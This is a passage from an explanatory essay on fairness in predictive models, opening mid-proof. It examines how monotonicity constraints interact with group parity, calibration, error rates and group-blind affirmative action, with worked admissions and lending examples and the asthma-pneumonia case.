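E[f | j] = Σ f(x, j) p_j(x)

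≤ Σ f(x, k) p_j(x)

= Σ f(x, k) [p_j(x)/p_k(x)] p_k(x)

≤ C Σ f(x, k) p_k(x) = C · E[f | k].

The second line uses monotonicity. The third multiplies and divides by p_k(x), and the last replaces every ratio with the largest one, which works only if no score is negative. For continuous attributes, densities and integrals replace shares and sums.

If both groups have the same mix of records, C is 1 and group k does at least as well on average as the other group. In the college example, C is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, so the upper bound on the richer group's average is 3.5 × 53 = 185.5, which rules out nothing on a 100-point scale.

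Still, no smaller constant would work for every monotone rule. Suppose the college admits everyone who scores at least 60, and count each admission as 1 and each rejection as 0. With or without the 5 extra points, everyone with advanced courses gets in and nobody else does, so the college admits 70% of richer applicants and 20% of poorer ones. The ratio is exactly 3.5, the highest the lemma allows.

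In practice, C can be very large. At Berkeley, one department attracted 21% of the men and 1.4% of the women, which makes C about 15. Adding inputs never lowers C. If the college also looked at test scores, for example, the old ratio for applicants with advanced courses would be an average of the ratios at each test score, so at least one of those ratios would be at least as high. Better inputs therefore make the comparison between two individuals more meaningful but can weaken the guarantee for groups.

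If some record occurs only in group j, C is infinite and the lemma gives no bound. C can also be infinite when each group follows a normal distribution. In a simulation by Cole and Williamson, the majority and the minority have the same average qualification, but the majority's qualifications vary more, so the ratio of majority to minority applicants grows without limit toward the extremes. Using one cutoff for everyone gave the majority 2.58 times the minority's odds of acceptance.

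The lemma requires the right order between groups, which a constraint on GPA doesn't provide. A model that ignores group membership gives both groups the same score for the same record, so the lemma applies to it in both directions, whether or not the score is monotone in GPA.

A monotonicity constraint on merit can even guarantee a gap between groups. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) call one of two groups disadvantaged if its share of the applicants at each level of qualification falls as the level rises. A larger share of the advantaged group is then above any cutoff a college chooses. So if a score ignores group membership and never falls as qualifications rise, the advantaged group's average score is at least as high as the other group's.

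### Whether repairing a model can widen the gap

Lemma 2 concerns a developer who replaces a finished model f with the closest monotone one, f̃, as measured by squared error. The developer does this by pooling adjacent violators across the groups, separately for each record. Number the groups z₁ to z_m, in the order in which scores should rise. Wang and Gupta define the average parity violation as

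R_f = (1/m) Σ (E[f | z_i] − E[f | z_{i+1}]),

where the sum runs over neighbouring groups, and they prove that the repaired model's violation is never larger than the original's.

The middle groups cancel out of this sum, leaving R_f = (E[f | z₁] − E[f | z_m])/m. The "average" therefore compares only the first group with the last. The repair can only lower the first group's scores, since it averages them with smaller ones, and it can only raise the last group's. Neither change can increase R_f, which captures the only between-group difference when there are just two groups.

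With three groups, the repair can make things worse for one pair. Add a middle group to the college example, half of whom took advanced courses, and suppose the original model was not monotone:

| | Richer | Middle | Poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with advanced courses | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Score without advanced courses | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| Score with them, before repair | 90 | 70 | 85 |
| Score with them, after repair | 80 | 80 | 85 |
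| Average score, before repair | 75 | 55 | 53 |
| Average score, after repair | 68 | 60 | 53 |

The repair replaces 90 and 70 with their average, 80. The richest group's lead over the poorest shrinks from 22 points to 15, but the middle group's lead over the poorest grows from 2 points to 7.

The lemma also covers only this kind of repair. Training an additive model under a constraint generally doesn't produce the monotone function closest to the unconstrained model. The lemma therefore doesn't imply the smaller parity violations that Wang and Gupta measured for constrained models on school funding data.

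### Yes-or-no decisions

Lemmas 3 and 4 apply to decisions instead of scores. Write Ŷ = 1 if the model selects an applicant, and let q_j(x) be the share of group j's selected applicants who have record x. Lemma 3 states that

P(Ŷ = 1 | j) / P(Ŷ = 1 | k) ≤ [p_j(x)/p_k(x)] × [q_k(x)/q_j(x)]

for every record x with which people in both groups are sometimes selected. The record that gives the smallest right-hand side gives the best bound.

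If the scores in the first table are percentage chances of admission, people with advanced courses make up 82.4% of the richer applicants who get in and 32.1% of the poorer ones. For this record, the right-hand side is 3.5 × 32.1/82.4, or about 1.36. The true ratio is 68/53, or about 1.28, so this bound is much closer than the 3.5 from Lemma 1.

However, this improvement is mostly an illusion. By Bayes' theorem, the right-hand side always equals the true ratio multiplied by P(Ŷ = 1 | x, k)/P(Ŷ = 1 | x, j), which here is 85/80. Monotonicity means that this factor is at least 1, so the lemma only restates the constraint. To calculate the bound, an auditor needs the records of the people the model selected, and can usually just count how many of them came from each group.

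Lemma 4 does the same for equal opportunity, which compares selection rates among people who would succeed (Y = 1). The ratio of the two groups' rates is at most c_j(x)/c_k(x), where

c_z(x) = p_z(x) P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, z) / [q_z(x) P(Y = 1 | z)].

This expression simplifies to the selection rate among people in group z who would succeed, divided by the chance of selection for someone in that group with record x. The bound is again the true ratio multiplied by a factor of at least 1.

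Lemma 1 gives a more useful limit when applied only to people who would succeed. C′ is the largest ratio, across all records, between the two groups' shares of these people with a given record. Group j's selection rate among them is at most C′ times group k's. The same proof works because the model's only inputs are the record and the group, not whether the person will succeed. An auditor could estimate C′ from past applicants before anyone runs the model.

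### Equal averages with reversed treatment

Parity doesn't imply monotonicity either. For example, the sports team that takes tall men and short women selects half of each sex, and C is 1 because the two sexes have the same distribution of heights. But at any height above the median, a man is certain to get in and a woman has no chance, while below it the reverse is true. A constraint in favor of women would fail for tall applicants, and one in favor of men would fail for short applicants, both by the largest possible amount.

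Real cases would probably be less extreme. Wang and Gupta imagine a national agency that funds poorer schools at least as often as richer ones overall, but funds richer schools more often in some states. If the state is the only other input, a monotonicity constraint on poverty prevents this, because the constraint applies within each state.

### Unfair scores that pass the test

A model that gives everyone the same score satisfies every monotonicity constraint. Hardt and colleagues note that constant decisions also satisfy their stricter criterion, *equalized odds*, which requires equal selection rates across groups, both among people who would succeed and among people who would not. Such a model is useless for choosing whom to admit, and it ignores everything applicants have achieved.

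A more realistic problem is a biased test. Suppose a test understates one group's ability by 10 points, so that members with a true ability of 70 get a 60. If the test is the model's only input, a monotone model can't score them above equally able people in the other group, who got a 70, and will usually score them below. Correcting the bias requires group membership or some other information about the test's error, which a constraint on the test score doesn't provide.

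A score can also depend on a proxy for wealth. A college might rank applicants by how many paid summer programs they attended. More programs never lower the score, so the model is monotone, but it mainly favors applicants whose parents can pay. Wang and Gupta acknowledge that harmless-looking attributes can carry sensitive information, and that the method is fully effective only if developers identify and constrain every relevant attribute. Someone still has to notice that the summer programs are a proxy, then decide whether to constrain them in the other direction or remove them.

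Hardt and colleagues construct two scenarios that show what a monotonicity check can detect here. In the first, the lender's most accurate score combines financial behaviour with a marker of race, such as the language applicants speak at home. In the second, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, which differs by race, and the most accurate score is wealth alone. They choose the distributions so that race, repayment and score are related in exactly the same way in both scenarios. No test that uses only these three quantities, including tests of parity and equal opportunity, can tell the scenarios apart.

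A monotonicity constraint can distinguish between two lenders whose scores have the same distribution within each group. If the developer requires that the marker never lower the disadvantaged group's score, the first lender's score fails and the second's passes. But the lower-scoring group does just as badly under the second lender as under the first.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 succeed. Monotonicity concerns only the order of scores. Halving every score in a calibrated monotone model leaves it monotone, but it then predicts 0.35 for applicants who succeed 70% of the time.

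Monotonicity can also rule out calibration within each group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a college that stops reading admissions essays. Disadvantaged applicants are less likely to write strong essays because their schools have fewer resources. Group membership made no difference to an applicant's predicted performance when the college read the essays, but now it helps predict how strong the unread essay is.

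Suppose that, among applicants whose remaining records are the same, 70% of the advantaged and 60% of the disadvantaged would succeed. Scores calibrated within each group would be 0.7 and 0.6, but a monotonicity constraint in favor of the disadvantaged group forbids giving its members the lower score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, in their model, an incentive to use group membership against the disadvantaged arises whenever a group-blind rule simplifies the true one by treating applicants with different qualifications alike. Adding group membership to such a rule makes it more accurate but reduces the number of disadvantaged applicants it admits. The constraint prevents this use of group membership, but the scores become less well calibrated.

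Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, use the word "monotonicity" for something else. Their requirement is that, within each group, people with higher scores are at least as likely to be qualified as people with lower scores. Even a score that is calibrated overall can fail this, again because of Simpson's paradox. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to applicants with a low test result and 0.6 to those with a high one:

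| | Qualified, score 0.5 | Qualified, score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 105 of 150 (70%) |
| Group B | 60 of 150 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Everyone | 100 of 200 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

The score is calibrated for applicants as a whole, and it is monotone in the test result. But an employer who accepts only applicants who score 0.6 will turn away the applicants in each group who are more likely to be qualified.

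Okati and colleagues fix this by merging neighbouring score levels until no group has a reversal. In the table, everyone would get a 0.55. In their tests on US census survey data, merging often made scores only slightly coarser and shortlists only slightly longer.

### Error rates

Monotonicity doesn't guarantee equal error rates either. Hardt and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and considered a lender that accepts everyone above 620. This rule ignores race, and a higher score can never hurt an applicant. Yet among applicants who would not have defaulted, Black applicants were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants.

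Suppose that groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, and that a model's positive predictions are right equally often in each group, though not always. Its error rates must then differ between the groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) derives this for tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend, using the identity

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the share of a group who reoffend, and PPV is the share of those flagged as high-risk who reoffend. FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool does not flag, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

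In the data for COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the odds of reoffending were 1.04 and 0.64. If the same share of flagged defendants reoffended in each group, and the tool missed the same share of reoffenders, it would flag Black defendants who did not reoffend about 1.6 times as often as white defendants who did not. Requiring the risk score never to fall as the number of past convictions rises would not change this, because the constraint does not affect the share of each group that reoffends.

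## Why balancing groups without seeing group membership breaks monotonicity

Since monotonicity doesn't close gaps between groups, a college may also want a target for how many places each group gets. If it can take group membership into account, it can meet both requirements by setting a lower cutoff for one group, because within each group a higher test score still never hurts an applicant. If it has to ignore group membership, the rule that reaches the target with the highest average test score violates monotonicity by rejecting some applicants while admitting lower-scoring ones from the same group.

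### The theorem

Ray and Sethi (2010), in *A Remark on Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, proved this for a college that sees only one test score per applicant. The college has room for a fixed fraction α of its applicants, who come from two groups, L and H. Group L scores lower, meaning that a larger share of L than of H falls below any given score. If the college admits the top scorers, L gets a smaller share of the places than of the applications. The college wants to raise L's share of places to at least τ while keeping the average test score of admitted students as high as possible.

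A group-blind rule gives everyone with test score t the same chance of admission, p(t). Let f(t) be the density of test scores among all applicants, and let s(t) be the share of applicants with score t who belong to L. The college maximizes

∫ t p(t) f(t) dt

subject to two constraints:

∫ p(t) f(t) dt = α, so that it fills its places, and

∫ p(t) s(t) f(t) dt ≥ τα, so that it reaches the target.

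Lagrange's method turns the constraints into prices. For suitable numbers λ and μ, the best rule also maximizes

∫ p(t) [t + λ + μ s(t)] f(t) dt.

The college can choose p(t) separately for each score, so it should set p(t) to 1 wherever the bracket is positive and to 0 wherever it is negative. It therefore admits everyone for whom t + μs(t) is above a fixed threshold, −λ. Here μ is the value to the college, in test-score points, of admitting a member of L. Since the college can't see who belongs to L, it gives each applicant a bonus of μs(t), where s(t) is the probability that someone with score t belongs to L.

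This rule can't be monotone. Without a lottery, a monotone rule admits everyone above a single cutoff, and only one cutoff fills exactly the available places. The college would use the same one if it had no target, and that cutoff gives L too few places. So over some range of scores, the bonus must fall faster than the test score rises.

The proof also needs the technical condition that s(t) is not exactly a straight line over any range of scores. Otherwise the bracket could equal zero over a whole range, and the college wouldn't care whom it admitted there.

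In Ray and Sethi's numerical example, the college has places for a quarter of its applicants. L makes up 40% of the applicants, and the college wants it to have 20% of the places. Scores follow a normal distribution in each group, with an average of 0 in L, an average of 1.6 in H and a standard deviation of about 0.7 in both. The value of μ then works out at about 2.18 points and the bar at about 1.98, which gives these decisions:

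| Test score | Share of applicants with this score who belong to L | Score plus bonus | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 98% | 1.63 | Reject |
| 0.2 | 82% | 1.99 | Admit |
| 1.0 | 26% | 1.57 | Reject |
| 2.0 | 1% | 2.03 | Admit |

Between 0.2 and 1.0, the test score rises by 0.8 points, but the bonus falls by 1.2.

Ray and Sethi compare this rule with three others:

| Policy | Whom the college admits | L's share of places | Average test score of those admitted | Average for L | Average for H |
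|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target | Everyone above 1.76 | 1% | 2.26 | 1.99 | 2.27 |
| Group-aware | L above 0.81, H above 1.90 | 20% | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.37 |
| Group-blind | Everyone between 0.07 and 0.30 or above 1.94 | 20% | 1.87 | 0.23 | 2.28 |
| Group-blind and monotone | Everyone above 2.13, and 14% of those between −0.92 and 2.13 | 20% | 1.75 | 0.15 | 2.15 |

Reaching the target lowers the average test score by 0.13 points if the college can use group membership and by 0.39 if it can't. Requiring the blind rule to be monotone increases the loss to 0.51. Blindness therefore adds 0.26 points to the loss, and monotonicity adds another 0.12.

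The blind rule also hurts the strongest applicants from L. Nearly all the members of L who get in score in the narrow band between 0.07 and 0.30. The college rejects everyone who scores between 0.30 and 1.94, which is about a third of L and about two-thirds of H.

The theorem assumes that the college wants the highest possible average test score. A college with other aims could choose a monotone rule, and Ray and Sethi note that a blind and monotone rule can reach any target up to L's share of the applicants. At the extreme, the college could hold a lottery among all applicants.

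### The lottery

*Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality?* (Chan and Eyster, 2000) models an admissions office that cares about both the quality and the diversity of its students. When the office can use group membership, it takes the best-qualified candidates from each group. When it can't, it generally randomizes instead of taking the best from either group.

They considered only monotone rules. The best of these has two steps, as in the last row of the table. It admits everyone above a high cutoff, rejects everyone below a low cutoff, and gives those in between an equal chance in a lottery. The low cutoff must be very low, because the lottery raises L's share only if it reaches scores that are common in L. In Ray and Sethi's example, about 90% of L's members score above −0.92, and the lottery fills nearly half the places.

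Suppose a member of L has a test score of 1.9. She would get in both with no target and under the group-aware policy. The best blind rule rejects her, and the lottery gives her a 14% chance, the same as someone with a score of −0.9. The lottery is monotone in the sense that a better score never lowers her chance of admission. But when the college draws the names, she will probably lose out to people with much lower scores.

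### The same effect in trained models

Cole and Williamson trained neural networks on simulated applicants and got both a reversal and a lottery without designing either. With a single cutoff, the majority had 2.58 times the minority's odds of acceptance, because the majority's qualifications varied more around the same average. Adding a penalty for unequal acceptance rates reduced the ratio to 1.13. But everyone with a qualification between 0.9 and 4.0 then had a lower chance of acceptance than someone at 0.9.

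With a monotonicity constraint added, the ratio was 1.11. The network learned a rule similar to Chan and Eyster's. It made acceptance less certain for the most qualified applicants, who mostly belonged to the majority, and lowered the qualification needed for any chance of acceptance. The constraint therefore didn't prevent parity, but it led the network to reject more of the best applicants. The simulation also shows that the conflict can arise whenever the minority's share of applicants shrinks toward the top, even if neither group scores lower on average.

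Cole and Williamson then used three real datasets:

| Dataset | People | Protected attribute | What the model predicts | Constrained inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, 1991 | About 17,400 students | Sex | First-year grades at or above the median | GPA and LSAT score |
| COMPAS | 6,150 defendants | Race (Black or white) | Reoffending within two years | Four counts of past convictions |
| German credit | 1,000 loan applicants | Age | Repayment | 7 of 58 attributes |

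For German credit, they chose the directions by intuition. Savings, current account balance, time in a job and credit history could only help an applicant, while a larger or longer loan, or higher payments relative to income, could only hurt. In the COMPAS data, they left age unconstrained.

They compared a monotone network, an otherwise identical network without the constraint, and an older method called Fair Representations, which describes each person by their resemblance to ten prototypes. Both networks were trained to minimize

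w × (gap between the groups' average predictions) + (1 − w) × (prediction error).

For each method, Cole and Williamson trained 100 versions with different random weights on the group gap. None of the finished models took the protected attribute as an input.

For a given gap between groups, the monotone network was usually about as accurate as the other methods or slightly less accurate. Cole and Williamson call the loss of accuracy "generally small and likely tolerable" on all three datasets. On the law school data, the monotone network also tended to give smoother scores, meaning that similar applicants' predictions differed less. This was less clear for COMPAS and German credit, where the true relations are probably less monotone.

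In the law school data, women tended to have higher GPAs and lower LSAT scores than men. When w was high, the unconstrained network learned to favor low LSAT scores among applicants with high GPAs, because that combination suggested the applicant was a woman. Many applicants, including women, would therefore have improved their chances by reporting a lower LSAT score. The network had learned the bonus from Ray and Sethi's theorem without being explicitly programmed to give it.

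Cole and Williamson measured score resentment (doing worse than one would have done with a worse record) by comparing pairs of real people in the test data. A person counted as resentful if someone else had a better prediction despite being worse on a constrained attribute and otherwise the same. In the unconstrained models, narrowing the gap between groups generally meant more resentment, while the monotone network has none by design.

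As Cole and Williamson point out, this measure underestimates resentment when there are many attributes. Two law students with the same LSAT score and different GPAs are easy to find. In the German credit data, however, two people are comparable only if they match on all 51 unconstrained attributes, and the test set had only 200 people. A low figure there is weak evidence that a model has no reversals. Changing one input of a real applicant and rerunning the model would be a better test, because it doesn't require finding a matching applicant.

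### Reordering through proxies

When an employer sees several attributes, a group-blind rule can favor one group without ever penalizing a better record, all else equal. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied methods that use group membership during training but hide it from the finished model. They simulated 2,000 job applicants. In the simulation, past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair, which had not affected hiring.

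The method nearly equalized hiring rates by favoring applicants with long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old rule would have hired, because their hair was short. It also hired several long-haired men who had too little experience to be hired under the old rule.

A monotonicity check on experience would not catch this. The rule was linear in experience and hair length, so more experience always helped a person whose hair stayed the same. The reversal appears only between two women who differ in both attributes. Someone could forbid the model to reward long hair, but that is easy only because hair length is obviously irrelevant. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives an example in which such a method favors applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in fields like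 machine learning. Field of study may be a legitimate thing to consider, yet the college's attempt to admit more women puts a woman in machine learning at a disadvantage.

Lipton and colleagues also ran a test on about 9,000 real applications, submitted over 11 years to a master's program at a large American university. Men's and women's admission rates were within one percentage point of each other, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. They then trained a model on the altered decisions, with and without the parity method. The other attributes revealed little about gender. A model trained to predict gender from them had an AUC of 0.59, meaning that it ranked a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man only 59% of the time. Even so, the parity method newly rejected 43 people, including 5 women whose records looked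 more like men's.

Setting a separate cutoff for each group worked better than the parity method. With no correction, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's. The parity method could raise this to 77.6% at most. Separate cutoffs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% if accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On four of five public datasets, separate cutoffs also brought the groups closer to equal rates at the same accuracy. On the fifth, both methods roughly equalized the rates.

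Lipton and colleagues prove that this advantage is general, at least when the true probabilities of success are known. For any fixed number of people the college takes from each group, the most accurate choice is to take those in each group with the highest probability of success, which is what separate cutoffs do. A blind rule that takes the same numbers but different people must have replaced someone with a less promising member of their own group.

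Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove a broader version of the conflict for any number of inputs and for every group-blind score that achieves parity, not only the best one. Parity here means that both groups have the same distribution of scores. If the best unconstrained predictions violate parity, and no record reveals for certain which group a person belongs to, then no group-blind score can achieve parity and keep the strict order of those predictions within each group.

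The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some blind score balanced the groups and satisfied monotonicity. Within each group, each new score would correspond to exactly one original prediction. This correspondence would be the same in both groups, because the same records occur in both and a record's prediction and new score don't depend on group membership. The new scores would have the same distribution in both groups, so the original predictions would too, which contradicts the assumption that they violate parity.

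The word "strict" matters because a score can still achieve parity by creating ties, as a lottery does. The theorem also concerns the order of predicted outcomes rather than of any single attribute, so a blind score that achieves parity can be monotone in GPA and still rank some people below less promising members of their own group.

Divol and Gaucher show that the most accurate blind score with parity depends on only two quantities, the original prediction and how strongly the record points to one group or the other. The model therefore estimates the attribute that the law or the developer requires it to ignore. The same happens with partial parity. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) derives the best blind scores for two ways of penalizing the remaining gap, and both depend on the estimate. One penalty moves everyone's prediction part of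 the way toward the fully equal score, while the other moves some people's predictions all the way and leaves others unchanged, so the choice of penalty determines who bears the burden of reducing the gap.

### When a simple score creates the incentive

A college with no target may still want to know which group applicants belong to. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's essay example, a college that stops reading essays can predict performance better by marking down disadvantaged applicants, who write fewer strong essays. It would use group membership against the lower-scoring group, whereas Ray and Sethi's college wants it to help that group.

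Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to rules that forbid employers from asking about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after such rules took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see whether applicants had a record guessed based on race instead.

They also prove that every simplified score of this kind can be replaced by a more complex one that is both more accurate and better for the disadvantaged group. Suppose 200 applicants, 100 from each group, have identical records apart from their essays. Applicants with strong essays would succeed 80% of the time, and those with weak essays 40% of the time. Of the advantaged applicants, 75 wrote strong essays, as did 50 of the disadvantaged applicants. If the college reads no essays, all 200 get a score of 0.65.

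Now suppose the college reads only the disadvantaged applicants' essays and moves the 50 strong applicants ahead of the other 150, whose average success rate is 60%. If the college has room for only some of the 200, it now admits students who are better qualified on average, and more of them are disadvantaged.

A monotonicity constraint in favor of the disadvantaged group would allow this change but forbid marking the group down. A rule that hides group membership prevents both. But the college's new policy does treat applicants differently by group, since an advantaged applicant with an equally strong essay gets no credit for it.

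### What to give up

If a college wants to admit more applicants from group L than a single cutoff would, it can consider group membership, settle for a smaller share of L than it wanted, accept reversals, or hold a lottery.

Using group membership sacrifices the least in test scores and keeps the order within each group. It also makes the preference visible, so people can argue about how large it should be. The objection is that it causes class resentment, because a member of H with a test score of 1.5 loses out to a member of L with a 1.0 and would have been admitted as a member of L. In 2023, the Supreme Court largely ruled out using race this way in US college admissions.

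Critics also say that lower cutoffs create the stereotype that students from the favored group are less able. Krishnamurthy and Edlin (2014), in *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions*, reply that blind admissions don't remove the difference in average scores behind the stereotype. If L's share of applicants falls steadily as scores rise, admitted students from L have a lower average score under every blind rule. In their sample of results from the ACT, a college entrance test, white students averaged 4.7 points more than Black students. Among students above a common cutoff of 20, the gap was still 1.9 points. Closing it would require a higher cutoff for Black applicants.

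In Ray and Sethi's example, the gap between admitted students from the two groups is 0.28 points with no target, 1.21 with group-aware cutoffs, and about 2 under either blind rule that reaches the target. The worry about stereotypes is therefore a reason to drop the target or, if it is kept, to use group-aware cutoffs rather than a blind rule.

Dropping the target allows a single cutoff, which is monotone, easy to explain and best for the average test score. Lowering the target isn't enough, because a blind rule still needs reversals or a lottery to give L any more places than the single cutoff does. But with the single cutoff, L gets 1% of the places in the example instead of 20%. Chan and Eyster predict that colleges will pursue diversity less after a ban, because it then requires a larger sacrifice in scores. According to FutureEd's *Affirmative Action Ban Reduces Minority Student Enrollment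 at Top Universities*, a study of more than 12 million students by Bloem, Edwards and colleagues found that the 2023 ruling reduced diversity at highly selective colleges, where high-achieving students from underrepresented minorities became less likely to enroll.

In the example, reversals produce an average test score 0.12 points higher than a lottery does. Ray and Sethi suggest that a college could produce reversals less openly by recruiting from two separate pools, elite high schools and largely segregated ones with lower scores. Within each pool, better scores would still help. But if the college used test scores alone, it would have to tell some applicants that they would have got in with a worse score. People who defend monotonicity on ethical grounds object to this, and such a rule also gives students a reason to underperform.

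The lottery avoids this, since nobody's chance falls when their score improves. A person rejected by one college may also get lucky at the next, which is why Creel and Hellman recommend some randomness. But the lottery lowers the average and gives luck a large role among people with very different records. Of the monotone blind rules that reach the target using test scores alone, none lowers the average less.

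Real colleges can mix these options. California's ban on affirmative action took effect with the class entering in 1998. In 2006, after protests about low Black enrollment, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) switched to a "holistic" review of each application. *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* (Zitzewitz, 2025) found that the share of admitted students from underrepresented minorities rose by about 3 percentage points. About 3,700 places went to different people, but only about 1,500 of those moved from one racial group to another.

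Among Black applicants whose parents had no education beyond high school, the chance of admission fell by 14 percentage points for those with SAT scores of 2100 to 2190 out of 2400 and rose by 9 points for those with scores of 1400 to 1490. Higher test scores still helped overall, but Zitzewitz estimates that their weight fell by about 43%. UCLA therefore flattened the effect of test scores, as a lottery does, rather than reversing it. It also gave Black applicants a larger preference than before, so its policy was not fully blind to race. Measured by what UCLA had rewarded before 2006, the loss from the change was four to five times as large as the loss from simply moving places between groups.

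In Zitzewitz's simulation, reaching the same share of Black students lowers the average SAT score by 8 points if the college can use race and by 144 if it can't. The simulated college can use only test scores, grades, family background and school performance, because courts would probably reject anything that tracks race too closely. An earlier study by Fryer, Loury and Yuret also let colleges use zip codes, and estimated that the loss from blind admissions was only about three times the loss from race-aware admissions. A better proxy for race reduces the loss from a blind policy by bringing the policy closer to using race itself.

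## When the requirement is undesirable or misused

A model can penalize good grades even when nobody has set a target for groups and the training data contain no noise or biased labels. The penalty then makes predictions more accurate, so removing it with a monotonicity constraint makes them less accurate. Whether to impose the constraint anyway depends on why better grades are associated with worse outcomes.

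### A missing input

Wang and Gupta's imagined university, where every student gets a 2.7, is an extreme case. A milder one shows who gains and who loses. Suppose 200 people apply to a law school, half with a GPA of 2.7 and half with a 3.0. Of those with a 2.7, 60 come from a strict college where that is the highest grade, and 90% of them would pass the bar exam. The other 40 come from ordinary colleges, and 60% of them would pass. Everyone with a 3.0 comes from an ordinary college, and 70% would pass. The pass rate at 2.7 is

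0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%,

which is 8 points higher than at 3.0. Better grades still help within each college. At the ordinary ones the pass rate rises from 60% to 70%, and at the strict one it could rise just as steadily up to 2.7.

If GPA is the only input, the most accurate model predicts 78% for one grade and 70% for the other. Under a monotonicity constraint, the closest a model can get is 74% for everyone, since equally many people have each grade.

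| Applicants | True pass rate | GPA only | GPA only, constrained | GPA and college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 from the strict college, GPA 2.7 | 90% | 78% | 74% | 90% |
| 40 from ordinary colleges, GPA 2.7 | 60% | 78% | 74% | 60% |
| 100 from ordinary colleges, GPA 3.0 | 70% | 70% | 74% | 70% |

The constraint gives the applicants with a 3.0 another 4 points, which is more than their record justifies. Graduates of the strict college lose 4 points, although the model already underrated them by 12. The ordinary applicants with a 2.7 also lose 4 points but still score 14 points too high.

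Suppose the school has 100 places. Under the unconstrained model, it admits everyone with a 2.7 GPA, and 78 of them pass. The constrained model leaves all 200 applicants tied. If the school draws lots, it can expect 74 of those admitted to pass. If it breaks the tie in favor of higher GPAs, 70 will pass.

With the college as an input, the school admits all 60 graduates of the strict college and 40 of the applicants with a 3.0, and can expect 82 to pass. This score also satisfies the constraint, because "all else equal" now includes the college. The constraint even helps the model with a case missing from the data. No applicant from the strict college has a 3.0, but the constraint ensures that the model would predict at least a 90% chance of passing for such a person.

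A school can't always fix this problem by including each applicant's college in the model. Many colleges send only a few applicants, so the estimates for them will be noisy, and a college's name can be a proxy for wealth. A school that can't use the college has to decide which applicants will bear the error. The argument for the constraint is then that the school, by announcing its criteria, assures applicants that good grades will help. But keeping that promise harms some applicants, including those most likely to pass.

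### Selection into the training data

A reversal can also hold in the training data but not among the people the model will score. Cole and Williamson note that the law school dataset covers only people admitted to law school. Someone with low grades usually needs another strength to get in.

Suppose half of the applicants at each GPA have a strong letter of recommendation. In the past, the school admitted everyone with a 3.5, but admitted applicants with a 2.7 only if they had a strong letter. The dataset does not include the letters.

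| Pass rate | GPA 2.7 | GPA 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong letter | 85% | 95% |
| Weak letter | 45% | 65% |
| All applicants | 65% | 80% |
| Admitted students | 85% | 80% |

The pass rate rises by 15 points with GPA among applicants but falls by 5 points among admitted students. A model trained on the admitted students will therefore penalize good grades, and in this case the school should remove the penalty.

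However, the constraint removes only a small part of the error. If the school had admitted the same number of people at each GPA, the constrained model would predict 82.5% for both GPAs, which is still 17.5 points too high for the average applicant with a 2.7. An auditor who checks only for reversals will miss this error.

If the school adds the letters as an input, the model still has no data on applicants with a 2.7 and a weak letter. A constraint on GPA then caps these applicants' predicted chance at 65%, a limit the model couldn't have learned from its data. To find out that their actual chance is 45%, the school would have to admit some of them.

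### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known reversal of this general kind comes from medicine, where past treatment decisions changed the outcomes. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each attribute a single weight.

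Another method in the project produced readable rules, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and worried about what else they had learned that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

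The pattern must be removed because it reflects the risk for asthmatics who receive intensive care, while the hospital needs to know their risk if it sends them home. A hospital that followed the model would withdraw the care that had kept the predicted risk low.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with a few pairwise interactions on 9,847 patients from the project, and asthma again appeared protective. They suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. A monotonicity constraint would do roughly the same as deleting the term, because the effect fitted to the data is negative and the constraint would raise it only to zero. The model would then treat asthmatics like everyone else. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes a tool for editing such models, calls its own change to the asthma term conservative, since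 asthmatics may well be at higher risk.

As with the strict college, adding another input may be a better remedy. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that if the model's inputs also included how much care patients had received, the model would probably learn that asthma by itself raises the risk. But a hospital deciding whom to admit doesn't yet know what care a patient will get. It would have to use the model to predict the risk without intensive care, and few asthmatics in the data went without it.

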